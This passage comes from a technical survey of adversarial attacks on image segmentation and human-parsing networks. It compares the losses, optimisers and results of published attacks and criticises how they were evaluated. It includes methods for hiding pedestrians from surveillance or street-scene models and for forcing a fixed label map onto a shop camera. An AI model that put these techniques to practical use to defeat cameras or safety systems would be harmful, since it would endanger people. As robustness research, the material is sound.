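which comes to 0.034 for the coat pixel and 0.023 for the shoe pixel. The priority is reversed, though only just. At a probability of 0.0001, the gradient is down to 0.0005. It peaks at a probability of about one third, where a pixel has typically just lost its label or is about to. The loss therefore keeps guarding recent gains and gradually stops spending effort on old ones.

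Results on a network that Croce and colleagues trained adversarially on PASCAL VOC support their explanation. At a budget of 4/255, the Jensen-Shannon attack was slightly stronger, leaving 88.7% pixel accuracy compared with 89.2% for the masked attack. At 12/255, the masked attack was stronger, leaving 31.5% compared with 38.6% for Jensen-Shannon.

### TsallisPGD and its moving target

If the best weighting depends on the budget, an attacker could try to adjust it with a single parameter. Matyasko and colleagues do this with the Tsallis cross-entropy,

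$$L_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}.$$

As *q* approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For any other value, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by *p<sub>y</sub>*<sup>1-q</sup>. At *q* = 0, the factor is simply the probability of the correct class. The coat pixel's gradient becomes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the shoe pixel's becomes 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which reverses the priority by about nine to one. The gradient on the correct logit is greatest at a probability of

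$$p^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q},$$

which is 0.75 for *q* = -2, 0.5 for *q* = 0 and 0 for *q* = 1. Lowering *q* thus directs the attack at pixels that the model labels correctly and with more confidence.

Matyasko and colleagues first ran the attack with *q* fixed. On the same PASCAL VOC network, accuracy was lowest with *q* = 0.5 at a budget of 4/255, *q* = 0 at 8/255 and *q* = -1 at 12/255. This trend agrees with what Croce and colleagues suggested about large budgets. At 12/255, *q* = -1 reduced accuracy to 31.5%, compared with 52.4% for ordinary cross-entropy.

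TsallisPGD therefore increases *q* in equal steps during the attack, from -2 to 1. Matyasko and colleagues picked this range from six candidates on separate validation images and kept it for every model and budget. Like SegPGD, TsallisPGD ends with ordinary cross-entropy, but it takes much longer to reach it. The table gives the size of the gradient on the correct logit for the two example pixels, assuming for simplicity that their probabilities stay fixed over a 300-iteration run.

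| | First iteration | Halfway | Last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegPGD, coat pixel (0.9) | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| SegPGD, shoe pixel (0.01) | 0 | 0.248 | 0.493 |
| TsallisPGD, coat pixel (0.9) | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| TsallisPGD, shoe pixel (0.01) | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.990 |

In TsallisPGD, the shoe pixel overtakes the coat pixel only at about iteration 250, compared with iteration 57 in SegPGD.

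### An upper bound for attacking mIoU

All these losses weight errors on background pixels and shoe pixels equally, so they target pixel accuracy. Attacking mIoU directly is harder because benchmarks pool pixel counts across all test images, so each image's effect on the score depends on the others.

Croce and colleagues get around this with an upper bound. Let TP<sub>s</sub> be the number of correctly labelled pixels of class *s*, which is the numerator of its IoU, and *N<sub>s</sub>* the number of pixels that truly belong to the class. Leaving the wrongly assigned pixels out of the denominator reduces it to *N<sub>s</sub>* and can only make the fraction larger. Hence

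$$\text{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac1K\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{\text{TP}_s}{N_s}.$$

The right side is the per-class accuracy, averaged over classes. It is a sum over pixels in which each correct pixel of class *s* adds 1/(*K N<sub>s</sub>*), so the attacker can reduce it one image at a time.

In the invented 100-pixel picture from the first section, the bound is close to the true mIoU. When the model misses the shoe, the bound is 75% and the mIoU is 74.4%. When it misses the whole person, the bound is 25% and the mIoU is 20%. Flipping one of the 2 shoe pixels lowers the bound by 12.5 percentage points, while flipping one of the 80 background pixels lowers it by only 0.3 points.

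The balanced version of masked cross-entropy applies these weights by dividing each pixel's loss by *N<sub>s</sub>*. The attacker takes the counts from the training images, so the attack uses no information about the test set. On the adversarially trained PASCAL VOC network at 12/255, the balanced loss left pixel accuracy higher than the unbalanced loss did (36.9% against 31.5%) but mIoU lower (6.7% against 10.3%). On a human-parsing dataset such as LIP, the same weighting would favour small and rare classes such as scarves and sunglasses, which parsers already label badly.

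### ALMAProx and the smallest change that flips 99% of pixels

The attacks so far, apart from DAG, fix the budget and count the errors. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, turned the question round. Their attack, ALMAProx, fixes the share of pixels that must be wrong and looks for the smallest L-infinity change that achieves it:

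$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad m_a(x+\delta) < 0 \ \text{ for every pixel } a.$$

Here *m<sub>a</sub>* is the margin at pixel *a*. Rony and colleagues divide each margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that multiplying a model's logits by a constant doesn't change the problem.

With one constraint per pixel, a 480 by 480 image has 230,400 constraints, and a Cityscapes image has more than two million. ALMAProx gives each pixel its own penalty weight. The weight rises while the pixel keeps its correct label and falls once the pixel is wrong, so the coat pixel gradually gains influence over the perturbation and the shoe pixel loses it. SegPGD and TsallisPGD follow a schedule set in advance, whereas ALMAProx adjusts the weights according to how the attack is going at each pixel.

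A few pixels may be almost impossible to flip, and their weights would keep growing and enlarge the whole perturbation, so Rony and colleagues require only 99% success. The attack starts with all pixels and gradually drops those furthest from flipping, until it has dropped 1%. It also multiplies all the penalties by a common factor, which increases while fewer than 99% of the pixels are wrong and decreases otherwise. In the 480-by-480 picture, 1% is 2,304 pixels, the area of a 48-by-48 square, so an attack on a parser could meet the 99% criterion and still leave a whole face correctly labelled.

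Ordinary gradient steps are bad at reducing the perturbation's L-infinity norm, because it depends only on the largest change. ALMAProx therefore alternates between a gradient step that lowers the penalties and a step that clips every change to a common limit β. A short search finds the β that best balances shrinking the largest change against staying close to the result of the gradient step. For example, if three colour values change by 0.9, 0.5 and -1.1 steps and β is 0.8, the clipped changes are 0.8, 0.5 and -0.8.

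For every model they attacked on Cityscapes, Rony and colleagues found perturbations that averaged less than 1/255. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated robustness because its attacks made larger changes than necessary. DAG, for example, keeps adding gradients until enough pixels are misclassified, with no step to reduce the total perturbation.

ALMAProx in turn proved weak against better-defended models. Croce and colleagues ran it for 500 iterations on 160 PASCAL VOC images. On a normally trained network, it did about as well as their own attacks. On the adversarially trained one, it could not flip at least 99% of the pixels in 77% of the images within a perturbation limit of 32/255. Masked cross-entropy reached that threshold on every image within the same limit, in only 300 iterations.

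### How much the choice of attack matters

Croce and colleagues' Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs a separate attack with each of three losses (masked cross-entropy, its balanced version and the Jensen-Shannon divergence) and keeps the most damaging result for each image. For mIoU, finding the most damaging combination of results exactly would take too much computation. SEA instead starts with the attack that has the lowest overall mIoU, then replaces its result on individual images wherever another attack's result would lower the score.

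SEA also changes the optimiser to APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size when progress slows. APGD is supposed to raise the loss, but each pixel that flips lowers the masked loss because its contribution drops out of the sum. Croce and colleagues therefore used the mask only to compute the gradient and monitored progress with the unmasked loss.

Runs also sometimes got stuck at the target budget, even though larger budgets reduced accuracy to zero. For a budget of 12/255, each attack in SEA therefore spends 90 iterations at 24/255, then 90 at 18/255 and the last 120 at 12/255. Each stage starts from the previous result, clipped to the new limit. In almost every case, this worked better than 300 iterations at a constant budget or three random starts of 100 iterations each.

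The table shows pixel accuracy under perturbations of size 12/255 for the adversarially trained PASCAL VOC network, which labels 92.7% of pixels correctly in unaltered images. Each individual attack ran for 300 iterations, while SEA used 900 in total.

| Pixel accuracy at 12/255 (%) | Croce and colleagues | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | not reported | 53.1 |
| CosPGD | 56.6 | 34.6 |
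| SegPGD | 45.3 | 35.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| TsallisPGD | not reported | 30.7 |
| SEA | 28.1 | not reported |

In the first column, the same network looks twice as accurate under CosPGD as under SEA. The second column shows that the losses alone don't explain the gap. Croce and colleagues had no code for SegPGD or CosPGD, so they wrote their own versions and ran them with ordinary PGD. They also describe CosPGD as converting logits with the sigmoid function, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues use softmax. Matyasko and colleagues ran every loss with APGD and the shrinking budget. They reproduced the masked and Jensen-Shannon results almost exactly, but accuracy under CosPGD fell by 22 points, which reversed the ranking of CosPGD and SegPGD.

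The loss still matters when every attack uses the same optimiser. Ordinary cross-entropy left 53.1% and TsallisPGD left 30.7%. The differences nearly disappear at smaller budgets. At 4/255, all six losses in the comparison by Matyasko and colleagues left between 88.7% and 89.2%, because no attack could change the predicted labels of many pixels.

TsallisPGD had or tied for the lowest pixel accuracy in 16 of 21 combinations of dataset, model and budget, and had or tied for the lowest mIoU in 13. Its average rank among the six attacks was 1.38 for accuracy, ahead of masked cross-entropy at 2.43, and 1.57 for mIoU, ahead of CosPGD at 2.57. But many of its wins are by a few tenths of a point, which the average ranks don't reflect.

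TsallisPGD most clearly trailed other attacks on Cityscapes against DDC-AT, an adversarially trained model. At 1/255, masked cross-entropy left 2.7% accuracy, CosPGD 3.0% and TsallisPGD 4.1%. On ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, CosPGD and SegPGD each reduced mIoU slightly more than TsallisPGD in one setting at 8/255. Varying *q* within a single run also did not fully replace separate attacks. On the PASCAL VOC network at 12/255, keeping the most damaging result from several runs with different fixed values of *q* reduced accuracy to 27.2%, but required several times the computation.

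### A weak attack makes a model look robust

Robust accuracy measured with any attack is only an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it and no attack can prove that a better one doesn't exist. For DDC-AT on PASCAL VOC at 8/255, Gu and colleagues measured an mIoU of 28.46% after 10 iterations of PGD and 10.51% after 100. SEA reduced it to 0.0%. Even at the smaller budget of 2/255, pixel accuracy was 7.1% under CosPGD, 3.9% under SegPGD and 0.2% under SEA.

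The models that Gu and colleagues trained with SegPGD seem to have had the same problem. The best PSPNet (a common segmentation network) among them still scored 19.23% mIoU on PASCAL VOC after 100 iterations of PGD. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, retrained such models with the published code because the original weights were not available. They attacked each image with ten methods and kept the most damaging result, and their retrained PSPNet scored 0.02%. The retrained networks and the test procedure both differed from the originals, but neither difference is likely to explain so large a drop.

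Testing a model with a single attack can greatly overstate its robustness. On Cityscapes, Halmosi and colleagues tested a version of DDC-AT at 8/255, calculating the mIoU for each image and then averaging. DAG reduced the score only from 49.63% to 45.29%, but DAG with triple the step size reduced it to 20.80%, ALMAProx to 1.35%, and the ten attacks together to 0.02%. DAG and ALMAProx have no fixed limit on perturbation size, so Halmosi and colleagues cut back any perturbation that exceeded 8/255. This puts both attacks at a disadvantage against models that take larger changes to fool.

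No method was strongest in every comparison. Against a Cityscapes model trained only on attacked images, the strongest single attack used ordinary cross-entropy, which does badly in the other comparisons. Halmosi and colleagues paired this loss with Adam, an optimiser that developers normally use to train models and that adapts the step for each colour value. Their attack reduced the image-averaged mIoU to 23.11%, while four attacks from an earlier version of SEA reduced it to between 25.14% and 28.41%. All ten attacks together reduced it to 21.82%.

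## How are attacks adapted to images of people?

The attacks described so far treat every pixel the same way. In a picture of one person, however, everything outside the person belongs to a single class, and the body parts and garments usually form one connected region. *HPattack* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this structure in an attack designed specifically for human parsers. Other attacks make people disappear from the label maps of street scenes, in some cases with one perturbation that works on almost any image.

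### HPattack's changes to PGD

HPattack is a white-box attack that changes PGD's loss, its step and its goal. Let *B* be the set of background pixels, *H* the set of human pixels and *N* the number of all pixels. PGD raises the average cross-entropy

$$L = \frac1N\Big(\sum_{a\in B} L_a + \sum_{a\in H} L_a\Big),$$

and HPattack drops the sum over *B*. Dong and colleagues argue that background pixels can fill much of the picture and influence the direction of the shared perturbation, although mislabelling them isn't the aim. In their test on CE2P, PGD left fewer pixels correctly labelled with the human-only loss than with the full one. The perturbation itself still covers the whole picture, since the colours of a wall can influence the label of the coat in front of it.

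HPattack also doubles the step along contours. A mask *M* has the value 1 on the boundaries in the correct label map and 0 elsewhere, and the update becomes

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,(1+M)\odot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)\Big),$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. Dong and colleagues expected errors at the contours to spread to the pixels within each part. The mask enlarges the change to the colours there. It does not give contour pixels more weight in the loss.

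Clipping still limits every colour value to the same budget, so the doubled step affects only how far a value can move during the attack. Dong and colleagues set the step size α to the budget divided by the number of iterations. In a three-iteration attack at 8/255, an ordinary value moves by about 2.7 colour levels per iteration, or 8 in total, and a value on a contour by about 5.3, or 16 in total. PGD starts at a random point, so a red value may start 8 levels below the original when the attacker needs it 8 above. Three iterations are enough to cover that distance on a contour, but elsewhere they only return the value to its original level. A larger step for all pixels might therefore also help.

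The last change makes the attack targeted by pushing the prediction at every human pixel away from the correct label and towards background.

### The combined loss

If background is class 0 and *y* is the correct class of pixel *a*, the attacker raises

$$L_{\text{HP}} = \frac1N\sum_{a\in H}\Big[(-\log p_{a,y}) - (-\log p_{a,0})\Big].$$

The first term is the loss of an untargeted attack and the second that of a targeted one. Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels, so the loss is simply a difference between two logits:

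$$L_{\text{HP}} = \frac1N\sum_{a\in H}\big(z_{a,0} - z_{a,y}\big).$$

At the sleeve pixel from the first section, the logit is 6.0 for "coat" and 5.2 for "upper clothes". If the logit for "background" is 2.0, the pixel adds 2.0 - 6.0 = -4.0 to the sum. The attacker increases this number by lowering the "coat" logit and raising the "background" logit. The label changes as soon as the "coat" logit falls below the highest other logit, which may happen long before "background" has the highest logit.

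In this form, the loss also avoids the main weakness of cross-entropy, because every human pixel has a gradient of exactly 1 on its correct logit, even if the pixel is already misclassified. DAG uses the same difference of logits, but with a randomly drawn wrong class instead of background. Some of HPattack's advantage over PGD may therefore come from weighting pixels equally, which has little to do with people.

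### Why a background target beat a random one

Dong and colleagues tested the choice of target by replacing background with a random wrong class for each human pixel. They kept the weighting the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the target. With the background target, the share of correctly labelled pixels fell faster and was close to zero by the 40th iteration. The random target also helped, but much less. They also report that the loss rose more than twice as much with the background target, but this is weaker evidence because the two losses measure different things.

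Their explanation is that the target should be as far as possible from the correct label, but this does not explain why background should be further from "coat" than "hat" or "left shoe" is. A likelier reason is that random targets for neighbouring pixels conflict. Neighbouring pixels share most of their receptive fields, and a parser computes their logits from a coarser grid of features, so the logits tend to rise and fall together. If 1,900 neighbouring coat pixels all have background as their target, the attack tries to raise the same class's logit at every pixel. With random targets, it tries to raise each of the 19 wrong classes at only about 100 pixels, so no wrong class's logit rises much relative to that of "coat".

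Background may also have its own advantage as a target because it is a common class that borders most parts of the body. A test that used a single garment, such as "dress", as the target for every human pixel would distinguish between the two explanations, but Dong and colleagues do not describe one.

The background target also works well with the human-only loss. At the edge of the coat, an untargeted attack on a wall pixel would lower its "background" logit, while the attack on the coat pixel beside it raises that pixel's "background" logit. These changes would partly cancel, so leaving the wall out of the loss removes the conflict.

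### The test on Look Into Person

Dong and colleagues attacked CE2P and SCHP on the LIP validation set at 8/255, using 3 to 100 iterations. They scored only the 19 human classes, excluding background. On unaltered images, the mIoU was 52.86% for CE2P and 57.06% for SCHP. SCHP's published score of 58.62% covers all 20 classes and drops to 57.05% when background is excluded, which agrees with their result.

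HPattack reduced the mIoU of both parsers, CE2P and SCHP, to below 5% in three iterations, and to almost zero with more. On CE2P, SegPGD took ten iterations to reach 5.93%, and MLAttack, which also attacks the network's intermediate layers, took 100 to reach 5.79%. Dong and colleagues also report a success rate of over 93.36% for HPattack after three iterations. If this is the relative fall in mIoU, the remaining mIoU was at most about 3.5% for CE2P and 3.8% for SCHP.

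In an ablation, the researchers added the changes to PGD one at a time to measure how much each contributed. The human-only loss reduced the mIoU to two thirds of its value under PGD. The doubled step on contours lowered it by only about another 0.5 points. Adding the background target brought by far the largest improvement, with the mIoU of CE2P after three iterations about 80% lower than under PGD. An attack that only pulled human pixels towards background, without pushing them away from their correct labels, also brought the mIoU below 5% in many cases. The pull towards background therefore seems to account for most of the attack's effect.

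Ten iterations of SegPGD already destroyed nearly all of CE2P's output, which hardly supports the claim in the abstract of *HPattack* that existing attacks on segmentation do not work well on human parsers. HPattack's gain is speed. Its three iterations require 30,000 gradient computations for the 10,000 validation images, compared with 100,000 for SegPGD's ten. That would help a developer attacking new images at every step of training, but the difference is negligible for an attacker with a single photograph.

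### Weaknesses of the test

HPattack uses hand-drawn label maps to find the human region and the contours. An outside attacker doesn't have these maps and would have to use the parser's own prediction instead. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) requires its attacks to use predictions rather than hand-drawn labels. The substitution would probably make little difference on large regions, which parsers outline well. It would matter more for scarves and sunglasses, which CE2P often misses even on clean images.

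The comparison also favours HPattack, because the attack and the score both concentrate on the person. SegPGD also targets background pixels, where errors add little to its score. A fairer comparison would have used a version of SegPGD restricted to human pixels, or DAG with background as its wrong class. The test includes neither, nor any of the attacks from 2023 onwards that correct the weighting of pixels.

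CE2P and SCHP are also easy targets. Both date from 2020 or earlier, and their developers did not train them to resist attacks. Almost any iterative attack defeats such a network at 8/255. *HPattack* announces a test against defences in the introduction to its experiments but reports none, so its results do not show whether HPattack is stronger than other attacks against a defended parser.

The chapter ends with an attack on SAM, a general model that divides images into regions. Dong and colleagues attacked its ViT-Base version and compared the result with SegPGD's. SAM no longer separates the upper clothes or pants in three pictures, or the hair and shoes in two others. These few pictures are the only evidence, and the chapter gives no score. SAM does not label the regions it finds, so it has no logit for "background", and Dong and colleagues do not explain how they adapted a loss that depends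 on one.

Nobody seems to have filled these gaps. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no attack on a human parser. The closest work from 2025 attacks other models that analyse people but don't output a label map. *Adversarial Semantic and Label Perturbation Attack for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) attacks models that list a pedestrian's attributes, and *Unveiling Hidden Vulnerabilities in Digital Human Generation via Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacks models that estimate body pose and shape. It is unknown how well SCHNet, Hulk or Sapiens2 would withstand HPattack.

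### Should background pixels count?

Many developers of general segmentation models exclude background pixels from training or scoring. Croce and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to expect an attacker to affect only the non-background pixels, so a model must be robust at every pixel, whatever its correct or predicted label. They therefore trained all their models with a background class, for a total of 21 classes on PASCAL VOC and 151 on ADE20K, and report that this had little effect on normal performance.

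Dong and colleagues leave out the loss on background pixels because they consider it harmful to the attack. This is compatible with the position of Croce and colleagues on how to compute a perturbation, since an attacker who wants to damage the labels on a person may ignore everything else. The two groups disagree about the score, because a score that excludes the background misses one kind of damage.

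Two attacks on the invented 100-pixel picture from the first section, which has 80 pixels of background, 14 of coat, 4 of face and 2 of shoe, illustrate this. One makes the model label the whole person as background. The other leaves the person's labels correct but makes the model label the whole background as "coat".

| | Person becomes background | Background becomes coat |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU of the human classes | 0% | 71.6% |
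| mIoU with background | 20% | 53.7% |
| Pixel accuracy | 80% | 20% |

The second attack looks mild if the score covers only human classes. The coat's IoU falls to 14/94, or 14.9%, because the union now includes the wall and the street, but the face and the shoe still score 100%. The result would be useless for virtual try-on because the program would paint the new garment over the wall and the street as well as the coat.

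Croce and colleagues are right about how to measure robustness, and their argument is even stronger for human parsing than for general segmentation. In LIP, background is an ordinary class with its own labels, and both CE2P and SCHP predict it. Dong and colleagues could have reported its IoU and the pixel accuracy without running more attacks. They write that HPattack caused errors in almost all pixels of their sample pictures, which would mean that background pixels were misclassified too, but they give no figure for the background.

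### Removing people and keeping the scene

An attacker who wants to hide someone from a surveillance system has a reason to leave the background labels intact, because anyone monitoring the output will notice if the whole label map turns to nonsense. Metzen and colleagues therefore distinguish a primary aim, hiding the people, from a secondary aim, keeping everything else as the network originally labelled it.

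Fischer and colleagues had pursued both aims on Cityscapes, with a separate perturbation for each image. Their attack gives each person pixel the label of the nearest pixel outside the person. A typical LIP picture shows one person surrounded by background, so this rule would label the whole person as background, which is HPattack's target for those pixels. Fischer and colleagues also try to preserve the labels of the remaining pixels, whereas HPattack leaves those pixels out of its loss, so the model could start labelling pavement as a shoe.

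Attacks can also hide people by altering only their clothing. *Fashion-Guided Adversarial Attack on Person Segmentation* (Treu, Le and colleagues, 2021) does this by overlaying computed textures.

### One perturbation for many images

The attacks of Fischer and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues compute a new perturbation for each finished picture, so an attacker targeting a live camera would have to run PGD on every frame. A universal perturbation avoids this because the attacker computes it once, on a set of training images, and then adds the same pattern to new pictures. Metzen and colleagues found such perturbations for segmentation in 2017. They had not been certain that these existed, because the receptive fields of different pixels overlap, which prevents an attacker from choosing the change for each label separately.

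The method is a targeted attack that averages the gradient over *m* training images before each step:

$$\Xi^{(n+1)} = \operatorname{Clip}_\epsilon\Big\{\Xi^{(n)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x L^{\omega}\big(f(x_k+\Xi^{(n)}),\,y_k^{\text{target}}\big)\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here Ξ is the shared perturbation and Clip limits each of its entries to the budget ε. The loss weights the two aims separately:

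$$L^{\omega} = \frac1N\Big(\omega\sum_{a\in\text{person}} L_a + (1-\omega)\sum_{a\notin\text{person}} L_a\Big).$$

The weight ω matters because pedestrians take up little of a street scene. If they cover 1% of the pixels and the weights are equal, the rest of the scene has 99 times as much influence on the loss as the pedestrians. With ω = 0.9999, the pedestrians have about 101 times as much influence as the rest.

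Metzen and colleagues also handled pixels that already have the desired label by setting a pixel's loss to zero once the network gives its target class a probability above 0.75. Masked cross-entropy is a later loss that uses a similar idea for untargeted attacks.

A universal perturbation can also fit its training images too closely. A perturbation for 1024-by-512-pixel images has almost 1.6 million entries, but only 1,700 of the training images contained pedestrians. Metzen and colleagues therefore computed a 512-by-512-pixel tile and used it twice, side by side, which halved the number of free values. Smaller tiles hid more of the people but changed more of the scene.

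They tested the result on FCN-8s with validation images from Cityscapes. At a budget of 10/255, varying the weight shifted the balance between the two aims:

| | Equal weights | ω = 0.9 | ω = 0.99 | ω = 0.999 | ω = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person pixels hidden | 41% | 70% | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Other pixels preserved | 96% | 94% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

Hiding 92% of the person pixels changed the labels of one in seven other pixels, or roughly 70,000 in a picture of this size, far more than most pedestrians cover. Metzen and colleagues concede that the label maps look patchy and would probably make a careful observer suspicious. The attack hid 81% of the person pixels at 5/255, but only 34% at 2/255. At 10/255 it hid all of them on the training images, so the remaining failures came mostly from overfitting.

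The same method can force one fixed label map onto every image. Metzen and colleagues give the example of a static camera in a jewellery shop, where burglars could make the system keep reporting an empty room. Their test used the label map of an unrelated street scene as the target. At a budget of 10/255, 91.0% of the pixels in new images took on the target's labels, and at 2/255, 60.9% did. At the smallest budget, this attack is more successful than hiding pedestrians, probably because the target is the same for every image.

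The perturbation for the fixed map visibly resembles its target. Where the target has buildings and fences, the perturbation consists mostly of horizontal and vertical lines. Given only the perturbation, the network outputs a map much like the target. Metzen and colleagues suspect that the attack exploits the network's useful ability to recognise objects at low contrast. Faint structures in the perturbation could then outweigh the stronger ones in the photograph.

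The perturbations also worked on CamVid, another dataset of street scenes, without being recomputed. There, the pedestrian attack hid 84.5% of the person pixels and preserved 79.6% of the others. On a different network, PSPNet, the perturbation for the fixed map reduced the IoU with the correct labels from 75.8% to 8.8%. The IoU with the attacker's target was only 9.5%, so the perturbation still disrupted the segmentation but no longer produced the chosen scene.

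### Generating a perturbation in one pass

A universal perturbation is the same for every picture, which probably explains some of the damage to the rest of the scene. In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2022) instead trained a second network, the generator, to produce a separate perturbation for each street scene. After training, attacking a new picture takes only one pass through the generator and no gradients from the model under attack.

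The segmentation model stays fixed during training. The generator outputs a perturbation of at most 10 colour steps, and the loss compares the model's new label map with an altered version of its original one. A second branch of the generator learns to segment the picture, because Chen and colleagues reasoned that a network has to locate the people before it can hide them. On Cityscapes, the attack relabelled 74.7% of person pixels with this branch and 62.9% without it.

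To remove people, the attack gave each person pixel the model's second most likely label as its target, because searching for the pixel's nearest neighbour took too long. This label is also the easiest to reach, since its score is closest to that of the top label. The rule would not carry over directly to a human parser. The second most likely label at the sleeve pixel is "upper clothes", so the pixel would still be labelled as part of the person. To remove the person, an attacker would have to set background as the target.

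The removal attacks on Cityscapes all allow changes of about 10/255 and use closely related networks. Their rates are only roughly comparable because Chen and colleagues also hid riders and the networks differ in accuracy.

| | Perturbation | Person pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Computed for each image | over 85% | over 97% |
| Metzen and colleagues | The same for all images | 92% | 86% |
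| Chen and colleagues | Generated in one pass | 74.7% | 91.4% |

The generator in the last row is 4% of the size of the network under attack. A generator twice as large as that network relabelled more than 96% of the person pixels. On two other street datasets, BDD100K and Mapillary, the small generator relabelled fewer of the person pixels (66.6% and 68.4%) but preserved over 96% of the other pixels.

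Chen and colleagues also made the model label people who were not there. The attacker supplies the outline of a person, and the model labels the area inside it as a person. On Cityscapes, this succeeded for 91.3% of the chosen pixels, a higher rate than for removal. Moving a person, which combines removal with insertion, succeeded for 67.7%. An emergency braking system could thus fail to stop for a pedestrian or stop for one who doesn't exist. The same approach might add a garment or shift an arm in a parser's output, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on street scenes.

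### Universal perturbations against SAM 3

The newest universal attacks target the successors of SAM. SAM 3 accepts a short phrase, a point or a box as a prompt and outlines the matching objects. Before it draws an outline, a detector estimates whether the object is in the picture at all. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, attack this estimate directly. If *r* is the detector's logit for the presence of the object, their loss contains the term

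$$(r-\tau)^2, \qquad \tau = \log\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -4.6,$$

for each type of prompt. Minimising it pushes the estimated probability towards 1%. Further terms do the same for the detector's local responses and disrupt the memory that SAM 3 uses to follow objects through a video.

The attacker doesn't know which prompt a user will choose, so Zhou and colleagues generate several versions of each prompt, such as paraphrased text, different points on the object and larger boxes. They compute the perturbation against the versions that the detector responds to most strongly, expecting it to also work on those that draw a weaker response.

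A single perturbation, trained on 1,500 frames at a budget of 10/255, reduced SAM 3's mIoU (the average overlap between predicted and correct outlines) from 87.54% to 0.07% on single images with text prompts. Without retraining, the perturbation also worked on three other datasets, where SAM 3 scored less than 1% with point prompts and between 4% and 8% with box prompts. The attack was weaker on videos, where SAM 3 scored between 25% and 41% with box prompts. A box probably helps because it shows the model where the object is.

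These datasets contain many kinds of objects, and the scores are not reported separately for people. The results also may not carry over to parsers. Zhou and colleagues warn that their attack depends on the presence estimate and may fail against ordinary segmentation models, or even against SAM and SAM 2. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), which introduced a universal attack on SAM 2, gives a similar warning because SAM 2 outputs outlines without class labels. SCHNet, a parser built around frozen SAM weights, would be an obvious model for testing whether such a perturbation still works with the additional layers.

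## What makes pixel-wise predictions fragile?

Small coordinated changes to an image can fool almost any neural network. Researchers have suggested that labelling every pixel adds further weaknesses. Each pixel's label depends on distant parts of the image, pixels near a boundary are classified by small margins, small regions are easily lost, and the network has to enlarge a coarse grid of features to the size of the image. Classes that look alike, such as the left and right arms, may be another weakness. Most of the evidence comes from models that segment street scenes and everyday photographs, not from human parsers.

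### Context from the whole picture

*Devil in the Details* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CE2P, added a context module to help the parser tell left from right. The module averages the backbone's features over the whole picture and over the cells of three finer grids, then attaches these averages to the features at every position. The whole-picture average extends every pixel's receptive field to the entire picture.

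The table compares two versions of the parser on the LIP validation set. Both have the fine-resolution features, and neither has the edge branch.

| IoU on LIP (%) | Without context module | With context module |
|---|---|---|
| Left shoe | 36.95 | 43.49 |
| Right shoe | 37.19 | 43.80 |
| Left leg | 50.36 | 56.31 |
| Dress | 25.11 | 31.02 |
| Coat | 51.52 | 55.81 |
| Face | 74.08 | 74.49 |
| Sunglasses | 33.30 | 31.97 |
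| Mean of all 20 classes | 49.11 | 51.54 |

Context helps most where the pixels alone are ambiguous, and hardly at all for faces.

Averaging features over the whole picture also lets an attacker change one part of the picture and affect predictions in another. Suppose the feature grid has 30 by 30 cells and the attacker raises one feature by 2 in nine of them. The average rises by only 0.02, but it is an input to every pixel's prediction. Raising the feature by 2 in all 900 cells would raise the average by the full 2. A small altered area must therefore change the features strongly to have much effect through an average. Networks with attention instead learn how much weight each position gives to every other, so a distant position can have a large weight.

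### Indirect local attacks

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, measured how far such changes reach. Their attack alters one region of a picture in order to mislabel another. A mask *M* is 1 where the attacker may change the colours, a second mask *F* is 1 where the label should change, and the two never overlap. The attacker solves

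$$\min_\delta \sum_{a:\,F_a=1} L\big(f(x+M\odot\delta)_a,\,y_a^{\text{target}}\big) + \sum_{a:\,F_a=0} L\big(f(x+M\odot\delta)_a,\,\hat y_a\big),$$

where *ŷ<sub>a</sub>* is the label that the network gave pixel *a* before the attack. The second sum keeps the rest of the label map as it was.

In the main experiment, the attacker could alter only static parts of Cityscapes scenes, such as roads, buildings and sky, and tried to make the model give vehicles and people the label of the nearest static region. Nakka and Salzmann chose 150 images in which vehicles cover more than 8% of the image, and 115 of these also contain pedestrians. They ran PGD for at most 100 iterations and stopped once 90% of the targeted pixels had the chosen label, so 90% is the highest possible score.

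One study compared a plain fully convolutional network (FCN) with five networks that collect context in different ways. PSPNet uses the same kind of pooling as CE2P, PSANet and DANet use attention, DRN spaces out the inputs of its filters, and U-Net shrinks the picture and enlarges it again. FCN, PSPNet and PSANet all have a ResNet-50 backbone, so differences in their results probably come from how they handle context.

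The table gives the share of targeted pixels that took on the attacker's chosen label. In the second column of figures, the attacker could change any static pixel by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255. In the last three columns, the altered pixels had to be at least 50, 100 or 150 pixels from any vehicle or person, in images of 1024 by 512 pixels.

| | mIoU on unaltered images | Any static pixel, small budget | 50 pixels away | 100 pixels away | 150 pixels away |
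|---|---|---|---|---|---|
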